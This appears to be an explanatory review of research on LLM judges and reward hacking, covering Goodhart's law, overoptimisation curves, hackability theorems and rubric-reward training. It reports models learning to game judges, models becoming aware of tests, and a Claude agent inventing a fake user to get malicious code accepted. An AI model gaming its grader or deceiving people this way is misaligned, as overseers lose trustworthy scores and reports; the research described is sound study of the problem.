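# Reward hacking of LLM judges through repeated editing: the case for and against optimising for an LLM's grade

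## What an LLM judge is and how work is optimised against it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates a piece of work. Researchers and developers use LLM judges to grade student essays, clinical notes, legal exam answers, research proposals and the output of other language models, mainly because expert human graders are slow and expensive. Many now also use the scores to choose among drafts, to rewrite a text until it scores higher, or to train a model to produce high-scoring answers. Some people, following Goodhart's law, expect writers and models to exploit any fixed scoring rule, so that scores rise without the work improving. Others think an imperfect judge can still be a useful target under the right conditions.

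### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input is ordinary text. The simplest set-up in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses one prompt containing an instruction, the question, the response to grade, a scale describing each possible score, and the reply format. The written criteria in such a prompt are the rubric. Some developers add a model answer or reference material, and in some systems the judge also receives earlier drafts and its own earlier comments.

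An LLM judge may give a score on a scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave each model the official rubric for a set of American school essays, then the essay to be graded, and required a whole number from 1 to 6 with a short rationale. A pairwise judge sees two texts and names the better one. A judge may also answer yes or no to each item of a rubric, as in HealthBench, a benchmark of health consultations with physician-written criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, with about 13 criteria per consultation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors and dangerous advice. In a chest-pain case, telling the user to ring the emergency number earns nine points. The score for a case is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. A judge can assess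 all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried both in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

Whether a judge compares answers or scores them can affect how well it grades. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which a GPT-5.4 judge agreed more with attorneys' rankings when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them against a rubric. On US law exams, though, a pairwise judge that had the rubric in its prompt only matched ordinary rubric grading.

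### How well judges agree with people

According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two early sources of paired chatbot answers. Newer models have barely moved that number. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found a match with human experts on MT-Bench of 79 to 85%. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

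kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The same judges reached only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole drop, since 85% raw agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if verdicts were split evenly between two answers. The 85% also leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie. The labels are part of the problem too. On JudgeBench, where the label records which answer is objectively correct, the strongest judge reached 0.88.

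Human scores on a scale are harder for LLM judges to match. Rangel and Davalos measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the statistic in which a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. Across 1,000 essays, 18 models with downloadable weights reached 0.27 to 0.60. Human raters reached 0.745 with each other, and the usual threshold for operational use is 0.70. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with an uncertainty range from 0.59 to 0.85. The scores from the 18 models clustered toward the middle of the scale, averaging 4.0 for essays that human raters had given a 6 and 2.15 for essays they had given a 1.

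Judges also differ in how harsh they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays. Each model's scores had a correlation with human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56 (1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step), but the harshest and mildest judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Other results are more favourable to LLM judges. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of human raters on Estonian essays. Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, now an old model, came about three percentage points closer to expert essay scores than non-expert humans did, although the non-experts were three administrative assistants in a small pilot. *InsightPro* (2026), which presents a system for generating research ideas,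 reports a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and human experts on 72 ideas. The correlation among the experts was 0.57, and the weakest judge's correlation with them was 0.43.

Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations with physicians' labels on yes-or-no criteria. The judges reached a balanced F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.80 to 0.85. Two physicians grading independently reached 0.756 with each other. The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because they were scored against labels that a review group had already cleared of disagreements. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, the three cheaper LLM judges agreed with the majority of human raters on HealthBench's own criteria 70 to 80% of the time.

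*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which reported a rate of agreement with experts. The rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In one of those studies, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so the reported rate can depend on how agreement is defined. The choice of humans matters at least as much. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the same judge's scores for the same summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge is unlikely to explain the low correlation with crowdworkers.

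On favourable tasks, a strong judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does. But almost all of these figures come from work that nobody had optimised against the judge being tested.

### From measuring to optimising

When a teacher runs a finished essay through a judge, the score may be wrong, but the essay stays the same. The score becomes an optimisation target once somebody uses it to choose, revise or train, because the judge's mistakes then affect the work itself. The same judge is often used for both measurement and optimisation. Rao and Callison-Burch note that LLM judges now apply rubrics in benchmarks and supply the rewards for training. The two uses differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard the process searches for high scores. More rounds, candidates or training steps increase that pressure.

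The gentlest of the common methods is the edit loop. One round goes like this:

1. A writer, usually a language model, supplies a draft.
2. The judge receives the draft and the rubric, and returns comments, a score or both.
3. The writer receives the draft together with the judge's output and produces a new version.
4. The new version replaces the old one, and the judge grades it.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the score stops rising. No model's weights change, and the writer works only from the text it is given, but it still revises each draft towards the judge's standard of quality. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the loop as a form of optimisation. The method became widely known in 2023 through Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, in which a single model writes a draft, criticises it and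 rewrites it. Developers now use similar loops on code, essays and research proposals.

In best-of-n selection, the writer produces n versions of the same piece, the judge scores each, and the developer keeps the top one without needing to know why it scored highest. Four versions give the developer little to choose from, but a search through 1,000 will turn up texts that ordinary drafts would almost never resemble, including some that happen to exploit a weakness in the judge. Many systems combine selection with revision. In the larger of *InsightPro*'s two workflows, six agents write five research ideas each, discuss all thirty, and then revise or withdraw their own, and a separate selector keeps five.

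Reinforcement learning (RL) applies the most pressure towards a high score. It trains the model that does the writing, called the policy, using the judge's score for each answer as the reward. The policy answers a prompt, often several times, the judge scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats with new prompts for hundreds of steps or more. The standard objective includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which slows the search for higher scores without changing its direction. A trick that raises the score in an edit loop affects only one document, but if the policy learns the same trick in RL, it also turns up in later answers to people who aren't using a judge.

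### Reward hacking and the parts of a score

Reward hacking is a rise in the target score while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise by splitting the score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the work does what it is for. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use human ratings or an independent judge instead. Bias is everything the judge systematically rewards or punishes apart from quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is any change in the grade when the same judge grades the same text again. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped when identical answers were graded a second time against identical criteria. Wang and colleagues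 define reward hacking as optimisation that raises average bias without raising average true quality.

Suppose a judge gives a cover letter 6 out of 10, a model revises it, and the judge gives the new version 8. The revision may have improved the letter by replacing "strong organisational skills" with a useful fact from the applicant's CV, that she ran the rota for a warehouse of forty people. Or it may have added a closing line that calls the applicant an exceptional match for the role. If this judge overrates self-praise, the two extra points come from bias. The letters may also be equally good, with the first grade low by chance. Grading the original letter a few more times, a check known as a regrade control, would reveal this: if it gets an 8 half the time, the rise means little. However, regrading cannot show whether a higher grade reflects a better letter or the judge's bias. That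 takes a reader who does not share the bias, such as an employer.

Because the loop compares one score with another, only the change in each part of the score matters. The dangerous biases are therefore those a writer can trigger by changing the text. A judge that marks every letter two points too low does no harm, because the two points cancel. So most of the 219-point spread in severity that Sunkavalli measured may matter less for an edit loop than for a student facing a pass mark, provided the same judge grades every round. Switching judges partway through can distort the comparison, since Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of a model could shift scores by up to 133 points.

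Noise averages out over many gradings of one text, but bias does not, which is why Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made scores more stable without making them more accurate. Best-of-n, however, keeps the highest score, which tends to belong to a lucky draft. Suppose ten letters are of exactly equal quality and the judge's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The winner's score will on average be about 0.8 points higher than the letter deserves, and with a hundred letters about 1.25 points higher. The winning letter is no worse than the others, but its score is too high. A fresh grading will bring that score down, whereas points that come from bias will remain after any number of gradings by the same judge.

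Even without noise in the scores, it can be hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better work or the judge's bias. The *InsightPro* experiments expanded short research ideas into full plans while holding the core idea fixed. For the multi-agent workflow, the judges' average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while scores for the importance of the problem fell slightly. The longer version may well be better for somebody who has to carry out the plan, but the higher soundness score is of little use to somebody choosing which idea to fund, because the idea hasn't changed.

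## The case against: any fixed scoring rule will be exploited

If a revised letter can gain points from the judge's bias, a process that keeps chasing points will sooner or later collect them there. The case against optimising for an LLM judge's grade rests on four premises:

1. The judge overrates some outputs, giving them more points than their quality deserves.
2. Optimisation keeps whatever scores well, whatever the reason for the score.
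3. With enough search, the process reaches outputs that the judge overrates.
4. Nothing inside the process corrects the error, because the judge's score is its only evidence of quality.

Scores will therefore keep rising after quality has stopped improving, and quality may then fall. With the judge that overrates self-praise in cover letters, a writer revising for a higher score will find that self-praise raises the score as much as facts do and is easier to supply. Because a letter has limited space, self-praise eventually replaces facts. The rule is "fixed" in that the judge and the rubric stay the same while the writer keeps adapting to them.

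A model can exploit a scoring rule without intending to cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. A well-known boat in a racing game hacked its reward without any concept of reward, by going in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applies the same reasoning to machine learning in general, where user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code, so models learn to score well in ways that nobody intended.

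### Goodhart's law and its variants

The idea is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once it is used "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits that wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996. The adage doesn't explain why the measure fails or how badly.

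*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising for a measure can fail. In one, regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be worse players than their height suggests.

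In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the work into a region where the link between score and quality no longer holds. If longer answers were better in all the examples used to build a scorer, it will keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score but not what used to produce it. Good cover letters often mention the employer's recent projects because good applicants have read about the employer. A revision that just inserts a project's name makes an unresearched letter look researched.

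Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. An applicant who knows that an employer screens letters with an LLM judge is in the same position as the breeders.

The mechanisms often occur together. Regressional Goodhart makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but the other three can make the work worse. A short calculation shows why the difference matters.

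### The best of sixteen drafts

A writer produces 16 drafts of a letter. The quality of the drafts and the judge's errors in scoring them are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is quality plus error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 points above the mean.

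How much of that is quality? For independent bell curves, Gao and colleagues prove that the gain divides in proportion to the variances (the squares of the standard deviations):

quality gain = score gain × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

The variances here are equal, so 1.25 points are quality and 1.25 are error. The same sum for better and worse judges gives:

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Winner's score above average | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
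|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect judge) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Less accurate judges produce higher winning scores, so a large jump in score is not evidence of a good judge. Still, quality improves in every row, and the gain keeps growing with more drafts. With an error of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is about 2.29 points better than average. If all error behaved like this, optimising for an LLM judge would be wasteful but never harmful. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, since anyone who knows how large the errors are can discount the score to allow for them.

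The quality gain in the table is also 1.77 times the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. The 12 models that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays had correlations of around 0.5 with human scores, which would give a gain of about 0.9. This estimate is probably too high for an edit loop or a best-of-n search, because drafts of one letter by one writer differ less in quality than essays by hundreds of students, while the judge's errors may not be proportionally smaller.

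Suppose instead that the judge grades 99 drafts in 100 perfectly, but one in 100 contains a phrase that wins full marks regardless of quality, beating every ordinary draft. Among 16 drafts, there is a 15% chance that the phrase appears at least once, and the expected quality gain is 1.50, not far below the 1.77 from a perfect judge. Among 100 drafts, the chance rises to 63% and the expected gain drops to 0.92. Among 1,000, the phrase is practically certain to appear and win, so the chosen draft is on average no better than one picked at random.

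So extra search first helps and then erases the entire gain, even though the judge grades 99% of drafts correctly. A study that compared it with human graders on a hundred ordinary letters would probably find excellent agreement.

### Heavy-tailed error

The magic phrase is a crude version of a heavy tail. A bell curve is light-tailed, whereas an error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Enormous errors are then rare, but not rare enough to ignore.

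Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask what happens to V as a search insists on higher and higher values of U. If V and X are independent and X has a tail a little thinner than an exponential curve's, a very high score usually means that the work is good, and the expected quality rises without limit (provided that quality itself has no ceiling). If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the likeliest explanation for a very high score is one huge error on an ordinary piece of work. They prove that in this case

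E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

That is, the expected quality of work scoring above the bar t falls back to the average for all work as t rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, because in the limit the optimisation achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) divides the cases similarly and adds a worse one, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the quality's, and score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

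RL's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't help against this. It is based on KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the policy's answers have changed. The starting model might give a particular answer once in a million times, and the scorer might overrate that answer by 10,000 points. Training that makes it a one-in-a-thousand answer raises the average score by about 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.006, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16 selection. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before.

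Kwa and colleagues found fairly reassuring evidence on whether real scorers have such errors. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two reward models, which are language models trained to output a number that predicts human preference. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case on random text. A direct search for sequences with extreme rewards also found only small rewards. But the part of their theory that makes light tails reassuring assumes that error is independent of quality, and they think this assumption fails in practice.

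A judge that grades from 1 to 10 cannot overrate a draft by 10,000 points, so a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic result in its literal form. The bound gives only limited protection, because an error can still ruin the search if it lifts a draft that exploits the judge above the honest ones. The magic phrase did this without ever scoring above full marks.

### The curves for reward models

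The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, and predate the use of LLM judges as training rewards. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or RL, and tracked the gold score.

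The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and have to be measured. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

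For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. Its square root, d, is 1.35 for 16 drafts, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formula for best-of-n reward after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, where it predicted well. RL does not limit the divergence in this way, since each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

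The gold score could not have fallen if the proxy's errors had been like those in the table of 16 drafts. Gao et al. attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the optimised answers no longer resembled anything in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although they compared only two sizes. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the initial policy.

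These results come from GPT-3-era models with a scoring head, not from a modern model reading a rubric, and the "truth" was itself a model from the same family as the proxies. The rise and fall has held up better than the exact equations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the original work never found an explicit law for the effect of more preference data, which a developer would need to predict how much labelling would make a scorer safe.

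### What the theorem on unhackable proxies proves

Even a carefully designed scoring rule is usually unsafe to optimise if it is a simpler proxy for true quality, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They define a policy as any way of behaving, including choosing at random. They call a proxy hackable if it gives some policy a higher average score than another policy that is truly better, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

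Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since a higher reward never means fewer rooms cleaned. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

That applies to a robot that makes a definite choice about each room. If policies can vary their probabilities freely, even within a small range, the theorem allows a proxy to be unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as true quality does. The second kind of proxy doesn't simplify anything.

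The condition is so demanding because a judge can rank every letter correctly and still be hackable. For example, a judge might score three cover letters 0, 8 and 10 when their true qualities are 0, 5 and 10. A writer who always sends the middle letter would average 8 from the judge, and one who sends the best letter 60% of the time and the worst 40% would average 6. Their true averages are 5 and 6, so the judge favours the first writer when the second is better, merely because it is too generous to the middle letter.

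In this example, though, optimising for the judge would do no harm, because the policy with the highest score always sends the best letter. The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, not that a search will move from the better one to the worse. The definition also counts a trivial loss of quality the same as a total one. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating any policy trained on one before using it.

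*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with true quality under the starting policy, but the policy that maximises it has lower true quality than the starting policy. This is closer to what the user of an edit loop wants to know, which is whether the final version is worse than the first draft.

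A positive theorem also shows that, for a finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking, subject to a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected. The original version failed for two policies, because a proxy can then only agree with the true order, reverse it or rank the two equal. Choosing once among 16 finished drafts is a finite problem, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. But the theorem doesn't identify the unhackable proxy, and it gives no reason to think that a particular LLM judge with a particular rubric is unhackable.

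### Who holds the view now

The most direct current statement of this case is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton for Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a model trained directly on an LLM judge's rewards learned to hack the judge.

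The experiments are in a paper of the same title by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, and rewarded it only when a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its solution. The reward was the average of eight votes by the judge on each solution, which limited the effect of a lucky verdict. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, as the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the true answers. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers instead. Adding an opponent that criticises each solution reduced the hacking, which is why the team's hypothesis includes an "unless" clause.

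This is good evidence that the rise and fall occurs with LLM judges as well as with the older reward models. It is weaker evidence that it occurs "no matter how intelligent" the judge is, because the trained policy soon became more capable than the judge. The policy hacked an even weaker judge faster.

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia. Christiano developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In Field's paraphrase, one reason for the risk is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for genuinely helping people, and that they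 are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested". If a model recognised a test and adjusted to it, that would be a case of adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues had thought beyond the models of 2022.

Christiano's main example was a Claude agent that, during a safety evaluation, invented a fake user to persuade a human software maintainer to accept malicious code. That example concerns deceiving a person to finish a task, so it is weak evidence of how fast an essay grader goes wrong. According to his interviewer's summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds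 of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that LLM judges overrate some outputs, but the argument also requires that the writer can produce those outputs. A judge might badly overrate letters in rhyming couplets and never cause any trouble, because no writer in the loop would produce one.

The argument assumes that optimisation keeps whatever scores well. Best-of-n selection does this by definition, and RL does it approximately. The assumption fits the basic edit loop less well, because each new version replaces the old one even if it scores lower. Most of the optimisation pressure in that loop comes from the judge's comments. Comments about missing facts can make the loop safer, but comments that reflect the judge's bias can make it go wrong sooner. For example, if the judge comments that a letter undersells the applicant, the writer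 can follow that bias without having to discover it by trial and error.

Most of the uncertainty is about how much is "enough". If one draft in a hundred contains the magic phrase, five unrelated drafts have about a 5% chance of including it. If the phrase turns up once in a million drafts, best-of-1,000 selection will miss it 999 times in 1,000, but a long RL run may still find it and then repeat it. The same judge can therefore be a reasonable guide for a few edits to one text and a disastrous reward for training. The four premises don't give the number of rounds it takes for the judge to go from reasonable to disastrous, or the size of the loss afterwards, because both depend on the judge, the writer and the task.

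Optimising for a score can still be worthwhile even if the model eventually exploits it. The mathematics model gained more than five percentage points before it began to lose them, and the gain would never have reversed if the errors had been light-tailed and independent.

The remaining premise is that nothing corrects the error, but a developer can introduce a correction by having somebody else read the work or by replacing the judge. Gao and colleagues estimate that in RL, retraining the reward model k times at equal distances raises the final true score by βd log k, on the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and distances add up. Stopping early takes less work, but it requires knowing when to stop. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy peak because they had the answers to the problems. Someone revising a cover letter has no answer key, and the judge's score keeps rising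 after quality peaks, so the score can't show them when to stop.

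## The case for: an imperfect judge can still be a useful target

A judge can make many mistakes and still improve the work of someone who follows its scores. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, write that a grader's scores "can be imperfect, so long as they are directionally correct for training". In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the judge's scores were directionally correct until accuracy peaked, and defenders of LLM judges want that early gain. They also argue that the alternatives are worse for a lot of valuable work.

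### Work that no program can test

A program can check whether software passes its tests or whether a number matches an answer key, but not whether a story is good or a research question is worth a year's work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton make this argument for using a judge, even though they expect models to exploit any fixed one. They point out that nearly every task has some part that is hard to test automatically. A coding agent, for example, should write code that other people can maintain, and it should not pass the tests by subverting what the user wanted. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended requests make up 56.4% of real use of language models.

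Human graders could supply the missing scores if there were enough of them. But one attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (fragments of words), and nobody can read that quickly enough to steer a training run. Even short texts take a long time to grade. Goel and colleagues allowed an expert 45 minutes to compare two research plans of at most about 750 words each. Their training set contains 6,872 research goals in machine learning, and the policy writes eight plans for each, so one pass through the set produces about 55,000 plans. At the same pace, experts would need more than 20,000 hours to grade them, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Carrying out the plans would take even longer, and in medicine it would raise ethical problems, especially early in training when many plans are flawed.

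An LLM judge can also catch faults that an automatic test misses. A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematics training in which the rubric penalises such reasoning. It also describes training that combined automatic tests with rubric scores and did better than training with either alone.

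None of this makes the judge's scores accurate, and the lack of a test makes their errors harder to notice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task. Someone revising a cover letter can read the judge's comments once and stop, but a company training a model to write better has less choice, because training needs a reward from somewhere. Whether an LLM judge can provide a useful one depends on how well it grades.

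### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, and that AI will learn such tasks first. Wei's examples are a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website, which engineers may spend years building but any layperson can see is working. If writing prose is one of these tasks, a model could give useful grades to work that is better than anything it could reliably write.

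Wei allows exceptions where an answer is harder to check than to produce, and these are a problem for essay graders. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. But preparation can make checking easier. Anybody with an answer key can grade a competition problem. Goel and colleagues similarly give the judge a rubric and a reference solution that the policy never sees.

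Motwani and colleagues turned the idea into something they could measure. For a given model, they define two quantities:

G = the average quality of a single answer

V(N) = the average quality of the answer the model itself picks from N of its own answers

A model has a "generation-verification gap" if V(N) − G is above zero for some N. The experiments used short fiction and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, acted as the reference judge. It preferred the chosen story to a single draft more than half the time, even when N was only two. The advantage grew with N and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

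A judge's choices only need to be slightly better than random to produce such a gap. Every judge in the earlier table of 16 drafts has one, including the judge whose errors were twice as large as the differences in quality. The fiction experiment therefore shows that the small models' preferences contain some information about quality, at least as judged by GPT-5.2, but not that the models are good critics.

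*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers a stricter comparison, on very difficult mathematics problems. Three models checked each step of their own solutions, which human annotators had already marked right or wrong. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so to score higher, the models must have flagged more wrong steps than right ones.

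Writing can also be easier than judging. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has many correct answers, the writer needs to find only one of them, while the checker must handle any borderline answer it receives. This probably applies to cover letters, since many different letters would do.

Critics mainly reply that the checkers in these experiments graded ordinary attempts, not heavily optimised ones. Optimisation depends on whether improving the work is easier than fooling the judge, and a judge that checks ordinary drafts well could still be easy to fool. Wei's conditions for easy training also support the critics. They include a truth that everyone agrees on and scores that track quality closely. An LLM judge of essays is fast and can rank thousands of them, but it falls short on both conditions.

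### Gains that outside checks confirm

Developers have used models' judgments in training since at least 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI. In that method, a model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and its preferences supplied part of the reward. Many recent systems give the judge a separate rubric for each question.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Stronger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with seven or eight criteria per question on average. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric requires the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, with further credit for explaining why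 doctors correct the problem only partly at first.

The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The best version beat training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

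The smaller number, from GPQA-Diamond, is the better evidence. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so its biases could account for some of the 31%, even though physicians wrote the criteria. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, which those biases cannot affect. However, Gunjal and colleagues chose their science questions to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, and they report no human ratings of the trained models' answers.

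A second experiment compared sources of feedback. Here the policy trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and answered 1,000 others:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
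| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over a bare rating came from giving the judge a rubric listing what a good answer contains. A model could write that rubric about as well as the human writers could, if it had a good answer to work from.

Goel and colleagues have stronger evidence, because experts read the results. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric and a reference solution for each. One goal is to improve software documentation automatically so that language models can use the tools it describes. Its ten rubric items include handling a large number of tools and deciding when to stop revising. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B, graded the plans written by the model being trained. It counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the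 plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words, because plans in early runs had grown much longer.

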